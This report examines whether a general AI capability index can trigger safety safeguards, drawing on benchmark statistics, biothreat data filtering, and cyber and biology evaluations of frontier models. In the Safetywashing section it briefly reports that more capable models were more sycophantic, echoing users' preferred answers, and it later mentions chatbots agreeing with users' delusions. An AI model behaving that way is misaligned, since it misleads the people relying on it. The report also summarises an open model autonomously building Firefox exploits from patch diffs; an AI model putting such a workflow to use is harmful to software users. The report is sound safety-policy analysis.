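3. Independent evaluators must have access similar to that of employees.
4. Companies must wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and a regulator can extend the wait.
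5. Authorities can block the training or deployment of a model that reaches a set capability level without matching safety and security.

The fifth principle is a level trigger, like OpenAI's. Neither Mynavi News nor La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* mentions an index, a benchmark or a perplexity score when describing it. The waiting period would also need some measure of capability, because someone has to decide when a model is much more capable than the last. After that decision, applying the rule means counting days, which are far easier to check than perplexity.

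Amodei is clearer than OpenAI about enforcement, since he would let public authorities block a model. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes his plan as more detailed than the other large developers' plans, but also quotes Democratic congressman Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

Anthropic has begun to do some of this itself. It postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January 2027, and will postpone it again if its safeguards are still inadequate. It is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on making the next generation more capable. It said it postponed pretraining to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and did not cite a model reaching a particular score.

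## Whether an index level predicts a particular hazard

Perplexity and benchmark indices both measure general capability, while a safeguard has to prevent a particular harm, such as a cyberattack or the release of a virus. A threshold on a general score works only if the models above it are more dangerous in those particular ways than the models below it. Whether they are depends partly on how many separate abilities the benchmark scores reflect.

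### How many abilities the scores contain

Principal component analysis can help to answer whether an index level predicts a particular hazard. The index that Hobbhahn and colleagues designed for the EU used only the first component, which is the largest pattern in the data. The method can also find a second component, the largest pattern that remains once the first is removed. In a tailor's records of customers' measurements, for example, the first component would be overall size, and the second might be how broad people are for their height. If the first component accounts for nearly all the differences between customers, one number describes each customer well.

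In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Burnham applies this method to the data behind the ECI, using benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores. The first component accounted for about half of the variation. The benchmarks that mattered most to it all had positive and fairly similar weights, so a model that does well on one tends to do well on the others.

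The method also finds components in random data, so Burnham compared his results with those. Only one other component stood out, and only slightly. Models scored high on it if they were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but comparatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models and GPT-5 scored lowest, so Burnham named the component "Claudiness".

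A threshold on general capability doesn't distinguish between kinds of skill. But an attacker who wants a model to break into a network probably cares more about its skill with computers than its ability to interpret video. Two models with the same index score could therefore pose different cyber risks.

Burnham offers two explanations for why one component dominates. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, each skill takes separate work, and the scores rise together because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. He considers Claudiness a bit of evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

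If capabilities rise together for a fundamental reason, the link between an index and a hazard should last. If they rise together because developers happen to improve everything at once, the link lasts only as long as developers keep doing so, and a developer that wanted a model for hacking could build one without raising its general score much.

Researchers disagree about how many abilities underlie language models' results. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one 2023 study found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and another from the same year found only one. Even a single strong factor would not mean that a model can do everything. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that psychologists use "general intelligence" to describe the correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities someone has.

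A Bayesian extension of the ECI from August 2026 gives each model four abilities instead of one. Leaving aside lucky guesses, the formula is

expected score = σ(a₁A₁ + a₂A₂ + a₃A₃ + a₄A₄ − D)

where A₁ to A₄ are the model's abilities, a₁ to a₄ are how much the benchmark draws on each of them, and D is its difficulty. The fit produced one ability for abstract puzzles, one for scientific knowledge and reasoning, one for long tasks that a model carries out as an agent, and one for older question-answering tests. This version predicted scores that it had not seen much better than a version with one ability did.

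The number of abilities is uncertain because only 6% of the possible scores exist, and repeated runs agreed on the same four abilities only after the researchers added assumptions, such as that new models in a family usually improve on old ones. But the result suggests that different hazards depend on different abilities. The scientific ability is defined partly by the biology and chemistry questions of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons. Hacking a network from start to finish probably depends more on the ability to complete long tasks. If so, the thresholds for biological and cyber safeguards should be based on different abilities, and a model could cross either threshold without crossing the other.

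### Correlations across all models

The case for a single number is that general ability and hazardous knowledge have been closely correlated. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured this for 26 chat models. They were testing whether supposed safety benchmarks really measure general capability under another name. Their method had three steps:

1. Combine each model's results on 12 general benchmarks into a capability score, using the first principal component. This accounted for 71% of the variation.
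2. Give each model the tests that supposedly measure safety, including WMDP.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between the two sets of results. A value of 1 means that both put the models in the same order, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the opposite order.

The correlation between general capability and WMDP accuracy was 0.88 for biology, 0.81 for chemistry and 0.86 for cybersecurity. (The paper reports these as negative because it counts greater hazardous knowledge as lower safety.) For comparison, the paper cites a correlation of 0.82 between mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams.

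Training compute predicted hazardous knowledge about as well as the capability index did. Among models whose training compute was known or estimated, its correlation with WMDP accuracy was 0.91 for biology, 0.83 for chemistry and 0.86 for cybersecurity. On this evidence, replacing the EU's count of operations with a capability index would have predicted hazardous knowledge very little better, at least in 2024.

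The capability score was much less useful for predicting how models behave. Resistance to three kinds of jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to drop its refusals) correlated negatively with capability (−0.28 to −0.43), so more capable models were, if anything, slightly easier to jailbreak. They were also more sycophantic, repeating a user's preferred answer more often. A general score is therefore a poor guide to whether a model's existing safeguards will work.

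Scores on general benchmarks also correlate with each other, though less closely. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same field and 0.68 for pairs in different fields. The ECI's correlation with the individual benchmarks ranged from 0.46 to 0.96.

These correlations, like the ECI's close fit, depend heavily on the wide range of models in the data. Ren and colleagues' sample ranged from a Qwen chatbot with half a billion parameters and a capability score of −7.6 to Mixtral 8x22B, which scored 4.9.

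### Why the correlation shrinks at the frontier

Height predicts basketball ability quite well among the general public but much less well among professional players, because nearly all of them are tall. Statisticians call this restriction of range, and it applies to frontier models too.

Suppose that a hacking test gives each model a score out of 100, and that this score rises by 2 points on average for every point on a capability index. Individual models scatter around that line with a standard deviation of 13. Across all models, old and new, the index has a standard deviation of 12. The correlation is then

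(2 × 12)/√((2 × 12)² + 13²) ≈ 0.88

which is similar to what Ren and colleagues found. Now keep only the frontier models, and suppose their index scores have a standard deviation of 3:

(2 × 3)/√((2 × 3)² + 13²) ≈ 0.42

The index still rises with hacking skill at the same rate, but the differences between frontier models are now small compared with the scatter. A model that scores 30 index points above another is almost certainly the better hacker, but one that scores 3 points higher is the better hacker only about 63% of the time.

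A safeguard threshold usually has to separate models with similar index scores. In the 2025 data behind the ECI, the ten best models were within about 5 points of each other, so a standard deviation of 3 is, if anything, too large.

In tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on a simulated attack on a company network, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, which scored above Sol on both the ECI and the Artificial Analysis index. A rule that covered only models scoring at least as high as Fable 5 on either index would have left out Sol, even though it did best in the attack.

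Some of the scatter comes from the hazard tests. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time on AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%. But AISI has also published a 73% success rate for Mythos Preview on expert-level tasks. The gap between Mythos Preview's two scores is larger than the reported gap between the two models, so nobody can say with confidence which is better at hacking. GPT-5.4, at 52.4%, and Claude Opus 4.7, at 48.6%, were clearly behind both. A direct test can be too noisy to rank models with similar abilities, but it does measure the hazard itself.

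### Removing the hazard and keeping the score

A correlation also cannot show whether hazardous knowledge and general ability have to go together. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on equal amounts of text, but removed documents related to biological threats from some models' training data.

The filter started with a list of technical terms. In the version shown below, it removed every document containing two or more of these terms from the main training stage, which was 8.4% of the documents. In a shorter final stage, a small AI classifier reviewed the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. The models then answered biology questions from WMDP, excluding those that other models could guess from the answer options alone, and took four general tests.

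| Test | Unfiltered model | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| Biothreat questions, multiple choice | 43.0% | 34.0% |
| Biothreat questions, each answer rated separately | 36.3% | 26.8% |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 44.9% | 44.8% |
| PIQA, everyday physics | 76.4% | 76.9% |
| LAMBADA, text comprehension | 47.1% | 54.1% |
| HellaSwag, common sense | 55.8% | 55.8% |

Random guessing would score about 25% on the biothreat questions, so filtering removed around half of the model's above-chance score on the multiple-choice version and most of it on the other. The average of the four general scores rose from 56.1% to 57.9%, almost entirely because of LAMBADA. An index built from these four tests would have ranked the filtered model slightly above the unfiltered one, even though it had far less knowledge of biological threats.

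The missing knowledge was also hard to restore to the filtered models, even with 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text. The more elaborate filters used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, so the extra computation is no reason for a developer not to filter.

The experiment supports Burnham's contingent world, at least for specialist knowledge. Developers can reduce a hazard without reducing general ability by filtering training data, and they could presumably increase the hazard by adding specialist data. A rule based only on the index would not adjust safeguards for either change.

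This evidence is limited because the models were small and the multiple-choice questions tested only whether they knew facts, not whether they could help someone use them. The filtered models could also still answer questions about biological threats when given the relevant passage. Filtering had not removed their ability to read and apply such information, so a filtered model with a search tool might recover much of the missing knowledge. General ability therefore affects the hazard, though it does not determine it.

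### Hacking outran its own trend

Hacking ability has also grown at a different pace from general scores. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates the length of hacking task, measured in human expert time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, the figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

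At 14 points a year, the ECI takes about 8.6 months to rise by 10 points. In that time, the length of the hacking tasks models can complete would increase by a factor of about 2.1 if it doubles every 8 months, or 3.5 if it doubles every 4.7 months. If a regulator had used the November estimate to choose an index level for cyber safeguards, that level would have been too high within three months, before the two models that broke the trend had appeared.

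The size of the jump is uncertain. AISI's suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all of them every time, so AISI could not measure how much further its ability went. AISI does not know whether the two models mark a new trend or a single jump. Estimates made under the token limit also understate what models can do, because without the limit the success rates were too high to calculate a time horizon.

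Mythos Preview's advance in hacking barely showed in the general capability trend. Ramez Naam judged that the model was not above the trend for the best models of all companies, while Epoch AI's hacking index put it around seven months ahead. But AISI calculated that the time horizon for METR's software tasks had been doubling every 4.2 months, close to its own figure for hacking. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of better programming and autonomy. An index of programming and agent skills would probably have tracked hacking ability much better than a broad index does.

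Even a hacking index would hide important differences, because hacking is not one skill. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by a company that tests models for security risks, compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Long attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
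| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

Astra was more than twice as successful in the long scenarios but hardly better at evasion. A bank that relies on spotting intruders would want to know the evasion figure, which an average of the four figures would not show.

The choice of hacking test can also reverse the order of two models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on 70 short tasks. But in the 32-step simulated attack on a company network, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was never at the frontier for hacking. AISI could not tell whether models stalled because they lacked a hacking skill or because they could not sustain a long plan. It also treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has far fewer of them. Still, under a threshold based on the short tasks, V4-Pro would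 have counted as equal to a model that gets further in a full attack.

### Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5

Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are useful to compare because their general abilities are close. The Artificial Analysis index and the ECI differ on whether Opus 5 or Fable 5, the guarded version of Mythos 5, is ahead. Anthropic describes Opus 5 and Mythos 5 as comparable on many evaluations and in their ability to do AI research.

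The two models also scored similarly on short biology tests. On virology questions with images, Opus 5 scored 59% and Mythos 5 scored 56%, while human experts averaged 22%. In another test, the models had two hours to work out how RNA sequences relate to an unknown property and then design better sequences. Opus 5 did slightly better overall than Mythos 5 and matched the best of the 57 people who had taken the test.

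Mythos 5 did better than Opus 5 on a longer task. Anthropic gave each model 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would attach to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, ranked and checked. Anthropic ran Opus 5 twice. One run gave up on telling the two proteins apart and produced 17 unranked designs. The other produced no designs, and no output at all for the last eight hours. Opus 5 repeatedly got stuck checking its own work.

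Anthropic relied partly on this result when it concluded that Opus 5 was less able than Mythos 5 to help develop new biological weapons. The evidence is thin, because it compares one run with two and comes from an early version of Opus 5. But the task was closer to real research than the short tests were, and it revealed a weakness that they could not.

The gap was clearer in hacking. Opus 5 had improved at finding software vulnerabilities but was well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them, the step that turns a flaw into an attack. Anthropic had not trained Opus 5 specifically for cyber tasks. No threshold on a general index could have reliably captured this difference.

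A general score also could not have determined the details of the safeguards. Opus 5 has the same cyber safeguards as Fable 5, except that it lets any user look for vulnerabilities in source code. It still blocks searching compiled programs, which attackers more often need to do. Anthropic could make that distinction only by considering how people use each skill.

### From a test score to real harm

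Even a perfect prediction of a model's score on a biology test would not settle whether the model could help someone do harm. The most direct evidence comes from a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in 2026. In the summer of 2025, they asked 153 novices to carry out laboratory tasks that together resembled building a virus from genetic material. One group could use the AI models of the time, and the other had only the internet.

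About 5% of the group with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about 7% of the group without it. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6.

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, even though models already did well on biology tests. It is much weaker evidence that the models gave no help. So few people finished in either group that even a doubling of the completion rate would probably not have been statistically significant. Models have also improved a great deal since then.

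AISI found a much larger effect on a different task. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. AISI checked in a real laboratory whether the plans were feasible. The two results are compatible because writing a plan and carrying it out are different tasks. But a threshold based on planning would have required safeguards for models that a threshold based on laboratory success might have let through.

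The same gap exists in hacking. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. A model that completes the whole attack there might still fail against a well-defended company.

### Whether a low score can rule out danger

Defenders of an index have a good reply to much of this. Even if a high score does not identify a hazard, they can argue that a low score rules one out, because serious harm requires a lot of general skill. A model that cannot follow a long plan or fix its own mistakes will make little progress on a cyberattack, whatever it has memorised.

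The reply has a natural mathematical form. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that every benchmark score depends on an assumption about how abilities produce answers, which evaluators rarely state. One of the models they describe is an "AND gate", in which a task requires several skills at once:

- If the model has every skill the task needs, it succeeds with probability 1 − s, where s is the chance of a slip.
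- If it lacks any of them, it succeeds only with probability g, the chance of a lucky guess.

If a cyberattack works like this, a model that lacks one essential skill is fairly safe. AISI's test results fit this argument, since no model could complete a single expert-level hacking task before April 2025. A model well below the frontier of that time is therefore unlikely to be good at hacking on its own.

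An index averages a model's scores across many skills, so a low result shows that the model is weak at something, but not that it is weak at a skill an attack needs. Suppose that an attack needs a score of at least 80 in each of two skills, and that an index averages ten. A specialised model that scores 90 in those two skills and 30 in the other eight averages 42. An ordinary model that scores 60 in everything averages 60. A rule that exempts models below 50 would exempt the specialised model, the only one of the two that can carry out the attack.

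AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go, is one such specialised system. It could do nothing else and would have scored zero on any general index. ESM-2, a model trained on protein sequences instead of ordinary text, cannot take the ECI's tests, so it would have no score. A rule that treated a missing score as low would clear it automatically.

Anthropic's tests included a small comparison of general and specialised models on the task of predicting which altered versions of a harmless virus would still assemble their outer shell. Opus 5, using only its own reasoning, did better than a simple application of ESM-2, a specialised protein model. This gives the reply some support, but a simple application of one protein model is weak evidence of what a specialist could achieve with a better one.

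Specialised tools also make it harder to decide what the index should measure. In another version of the same test, Anthropic gave its models access to ESM-2, a specialised biology model. A general model can plan while a specialised model makes biological predictions, so together they may be able to do what neither could do alone. Giving the general model this tool would not change its index score.

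The reply is therefore reasonable for a general-purpose chatbot with ordinary training data and no specialised tools, if it scores well below every such model that has shown the hazard. It is much weaker for a model trained on hacking or biology, or one that uses specialised software. It also does not cover harms that need little skill, such as a chatbot agreeing with a user's delusions.

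## One threshold applied to the models of 2025 and 2026

If danger rises in step with general ability, a single index level should roughly separate the models that developers treated as dangerous from those they did not. This can be checked against several such decisions that developers announced in 2025 and 2026. The scores below come from Epoch AI's table of 1 September 2026 unless stated otherwise. The comparison with the decisions is this report's own calculation.

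### Five decisions

| Date | Model | Decision | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic adds stronger protections, mainly against misuse for weapons of mass destruction | 143.0 |
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI treats it as High in biology | No score |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI treats it as High in cybersecurity | 156.2 |
| 7 April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic withholds it from general release | No score |
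| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI places it at the Critical level in cybersecurity | 169 |

High and Critical are levels in OpenAI's safety framework, and Critical is the more severe. Astra's score comes from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter.

This section uses rough substitutes for the missing scores of ChatGPT agent and Mythos Preview. When ChatGPT agent came out, OpenAI's highest-scoring model was o3-pro, at 147.5. Ramez Naam judged that Mythos Preview was not ahead of the trend for the best models across all companies. That trend stood at 159.5 on the day Mythos Preview was announced. New frontier models' scores vary by several points on either side of the trend, so Mythos Preview could have scored above or below 160.

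With these substitutes, the scores rise from one decision to the next, which is some support for using an index. But a threshold low enough to cover Opus 4 would also have covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini, which had all come out earlier in the spring with higher scores. OpenAI did not treat a model as High in biology until ChatGPT agent. The same threshold would later have covered GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model of its family, which scores 146.3.

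### Four thresholds

Suppose a rule had required safeguards starting with the first model to reach 150, 155, 160 or 165 on the index. The table shows how many days before or after each decision that model came out.

| Threshold | First model across | Opus 4 | ChatGPT agent | GPT-5.3-Codex | Mythos Preview | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 77 late | 21 late | 182 early | 243 early | 390 early |
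| 155 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 December 2025 | 203 late | 147 late | 56 early | 117 early | 264 early |
| 160 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 23 April 2026 | 336 late | 280 late | 77 late | 16 late | 131 early |
| 165 | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | 469 late | 413 late | 210 late | 149 late | 2 late |

All four thresholds would have triggered too late for the biology decisions. For hacking, a threshold of 155 works best, triggering eight weeks before OpenAI's first High rating. A threshold of 160 would have missed that rating and triggered two weeks after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview.

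The drawback of an early warning is the number of other models that the rule covers. By 13 August 2026, 41 models in the table had reached 150, 20 had reached 155, four had reached 160 and none had reached 165. GPT-5.3-Codex is the only one of the 41 that appears in the list of decisions. That leaves 40 models without a matching decision at a threshold of 150, 19 at 155 and four at 160.

Those counts overstate the number of false alarms, because developers often kept their safeguards for later models without announcing them again. For example, Claude Fable 5 is one of the four above 160, and Anthropic wrote at its launch that "Mythos-class models have reached a threshold where they present significant risks".

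A fairer count includes only the models that reached 150 before OpenAI first rated a model High for hacking. There were six: GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. If the rule had required cyber safeguards at 150, all six would have needed them earlier than OpenAI's own tests suggested. With a threshold of 155, only GPT-5.2 Pro would have needed them early.

Six of the 20 models above 155 came from Moonshot, Alibaba, Meta, xAI, Google and DeepSeek rather than from OpenAI or Anthropic. None of the five decisions concerns these six models. They are not necessarily false alarms, because a company that tests its models less will also find fewer dangerous capabilities.

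The date alone would have predicted the first crossing almost as well as the index. The straight line that Epoch AI fitted to the leading reasoning models reaches 150, 155, 160 and 165 within about eight days of the real crossings. Epoch AI fitted the line afterwards, using many of the same models, so the close match is partly a result of the fitting. Still, as long as the frontier climbs steadily, a trigger set at a score of 155 would take effect at nearly the same time as one set for mid-December 2025. The index adds more after the first crossing, when a regulator has to decide which of the following year's models have also reached the threshold.

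### Three points either way

At the frontier, the 90% interval around an ECI score is about 3 points on each side. The next table shows the first model to cross each threshold when the threshold is shifted by that much, with the number of models covered by 13 August 2026 in brackets.

| Threshold | 3 points lower | As set | 3 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | o3, April 2025 (55) | GPT-5, August 2025 (41) | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 (30) |
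| 155 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 (34) | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 (20) | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 (7) |
| 160 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 (10) | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 (4) | September 2026 (0) |
| 165 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 (1) | September 2026 (0) | September 2026 (0) |

Each threshold can switch from early to late, or the reverse, for at least one decision:

- **150** comes 77 days after the decision on Opus 4, but 36 days before it if lowered to 147.
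- **155** comes 56 days before the High rating for GPT-5.3-Codex, but 28 days after it if raised to 158.
- **160** comes 16 days after the restriction of Mythos Preview, but 33 days before it if lowered to 157.
- **165** comes 2 days after the Critical rating for Astra, but 84 days before it if lowered to 162.

A shift of 3 points is too harsh a test for the threshold of 150, because models that score close to GPT-5 have narrower intervals. Lowering that threshold by 1.5 points changes nothing, since no model before GPT-5 reached 148.5. The other three results are harder to dismiss. A regulator who chose 155 because it gave eight weeks of warning would have been relying on a lead smaller than the error of the index.

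### Two pairs of neighbours

GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 both came out on 5 February 2026, with scores of 156.2 and 155.0 (154.98 before rounding). A threshold of 155 would have required cyber safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI also judged necessary, but would have exempted Opus 4.6 by 0.02 points.

That agreement would have been luck, because if the errors in the two scores are independent, there is only about a 73% chance that GPT-5.3-Codex is the more capable model.

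The companies' decisions also do not show that one model was the better hacker. OpenAI had a formal level for cybersecurity and decided to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as having reached it. Two months later, Anthropic's list of the catastrophic risks covered by its policy included chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, but had no separate category for hacking. Anthropic still tested hacking in detail, but it had no formal cybersecurity level that it could say a model had reached.

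The second pair dates from 1 September, when OpenAI announced Astra's Critical rating and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1. Bogaart and colleagues estimate a 99% probability that Astra is more capable than Fable 5.1, and a 72% probability that it is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. If the uncertainty in both comparisons is about the same size, Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 is about four times its lead over Opus 5.5.

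A small gap between two scores can be enough for near certainty about their order. If the standard error of the difference were 1 point, a probability of 99% would correspond to a gap of 2.3 points and put Fable 5.1 near 167. Fable 5.1 would then have been the first model past 165, two days before Astra's release, and a rule at 165 would have applied to both. Only a threshold between their two scores would have applied to Astra alone. If the standard error were 2 points, the gap would be 4.7 points and Fable 5.1 would fall just short of 165.

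Fable 5.1 tied with Astra on the Artificial Analysis index partly because of skills that have little to do with hacking. Its accuracy on factual questions was 67.2%, the highest that Artificial Analysis had measured (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

A third comparison is cleaner because both models come from one company and fall under one framework. Claude Opus 5 scores 161.6 and Fable 5 scores 162.5, so a threshold of 160 covers both. Fable 5 falls back to a weaker model for questions about biology and chemistry, but Opus 5 does not. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* attributes this difference to Anthropic's judgment that Opus 5 is less dangerous in those fields. A rule that imposed Fable 5's safeguards at 160 would have blocked harmless science questions to Opus 5 for no benefit that Anthropic could identify.

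### An exploit for $1,000

The five decisions all concern closed models, whose developers can refuse requests or withdraw access, but Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has open weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained the model to find software vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai first gave it only to selected security partners. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company delayed publishing the weights because of the cybersecurity risk. This was therefore also a hazard decision, though a temporary one.

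In November, Epoch AI reported testing whether GLM-5.3 could exploit the patch gap, the period between the publication of a security fix and its arrival on users' machines. During that time, an attacker can read the fix and work out what it repairs. The researchers gave the model a version of the Firefox browser and the public code changes made since its release. The model had to build a web page that would steal visitors' files, working offline and without human help.

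GLM 5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions, for about $1,000 each. *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), a Russian news report, adds that the versions date from 17 September to 26 October and that each attack took 12 to 48 hours. The model had to pick out the security fixes from the other changes, choose flaws it could use, chain them together and finally escape the sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the computer.

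For that step, the model rediscovered the same unpublished flaw each time, so the six successes are not independent evidence. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed the flaw on 27 October after Epoch AI reported it. The researchers also spent about $100,000 trying to repeat the attack on Chrome, and failed. The result depends on the target as well as the model, though Bogaart and colleagues warn that better prompting or a stronger model could change the outcome.

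Tests by Anthropic support the same conclusion. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference well within chance. On 100 harder tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4%, while Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, succeeded in none. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and favours controlled access, but Epoch AI's test supports Anthropic's main finding.

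Epoch AI's September table does not include GLM-5.3, so its index level has to be estimated. GLM-5.2 scored 152.0. Independent tests put GLM-5.3 level with the best open-weights model available when GLM-5.3 was released, which was probably Kimi K3, at 157.3. GLM-5.3 would therefore probably have scored between 152 and 157. A threshold of 150 would have covered it, one of 155 might or might not have, and one of 160 would very likely have missed it.

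GLM-5.3 was probably several points below Mythos Preview on the ECI but built nearly as many exploits in Anthropic's test, which is a problem for a general index. Anthropic also restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners, while anyone can download GLM-5.3 and remove its refusals. The ECI measures only capability, so it doesn't reflect this difference in access.

An index of hacking ability places GLM-5.3 lower than Anthropic's test does. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that it leads the open-weights models on the Cyber ECI, at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. According to Epoch AI, open-weights models have lagged by an average of four months, or 8 points, on the general index since January. By these figures, a general score would make an open model look closer to the frontier in hacking than it is. Even so, GLM-5.3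 could attack a browser with over 200 million users. Closed models reached its Cyber ECI level at about the time OpenAI first gave a model a High rating for hacking, six or seven months before GLM-5.3's release in August.

### Scores that nobody had at the time

This exercise depends on hindsight. Epoch AI did not publish the ECI until the autumn of 2025, so no regulator could have applied it to Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent when they were released. Refitting has also changed the scores since then. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, once scored 154.0 but has 153.1 in the September table.

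Such revisions matter most at the threshold of 155. GPT-5.2 Pro clears it by only 0.07 points, and Bogaart and colleagues report that the recent change of method moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about a point on average. If GPT-5.2 Pro had scored a tenth of a point lower, GPT-5.3-Codex itself would have been the first model to cross the threshold, and the eight weeks of warning would have disappeared. In practice, warnings would also have come later than the table suggests, because testers need time to run the benchmarks after a release.

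The decisions are also an imperfect standard. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed the stronger protections, and OpenAI described its High ratings for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex as precautions. Each decision came when a company could no longer rule out a danger, possibly well before the danger arrived. A threshold reached 77 days after a decision might therefore still have come in time, or it might have come too late. Five decisions by two companies are too few to tell.

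### A threshold fixed in November 2025

Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November 2026 and scored 174, according to Bogaart and colleagues. A year earlier, the highest score was GPT-5 Pro's 150.3.

If a regulator had then set a threshold at 165, to leave room for about a year of progress at 14 points a year, the first model should have reached it near the end of November 2026. Astra passed it in early September, almost three months sooner, and Fable 5.2 was 9 points above it before the expected date.

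The 9-point gap is much larger than the index's error, so the rule would clearly have covered Fable 5.2. But it would have required the same of Fable 5.2 as of a model that scored 165. When the ECI was new, Epoch AI found that the length of software task a model could complete roughly doubled with a 5-point gain. If that still holds, Fable 5.2 can complete tasks about 3.5 times as long as a model at the threshold can. A regulator who wanted to distinguish the two would have needed a second threshold, and one at 175 would not have covered Fable 5.2, which scored 174.

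The jump was unusual, but Fable 5.2's score was at the top edge of the range projected from Epoch AI's earlier trend line. Extended to 9 November, that line gives about 168, with a 90% range from 164 to 174. The rise of nearly 24 points in a year also overstates how much progress sped up, because the starting point, GPT-5 Pro, was about 3 points below the line. Bogaart and colleagues call Fable 5.2's score just one data point.

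The regulator would also have had to decide in November 2025 what the threshold required. If it had limited models above 165 to selected partners, as Anthropic later did with Mythos Preview, the public could not have used Fable 5.2. Anthropic instead released it to the public, with classifiers that blocked fewer requests than Fable 5.1's. In the seven months between withholding Mythos Preview and releasing Fable 5.2, Anthropic had worked on safeguards that a requirement written in 2025 could not have taken into account.
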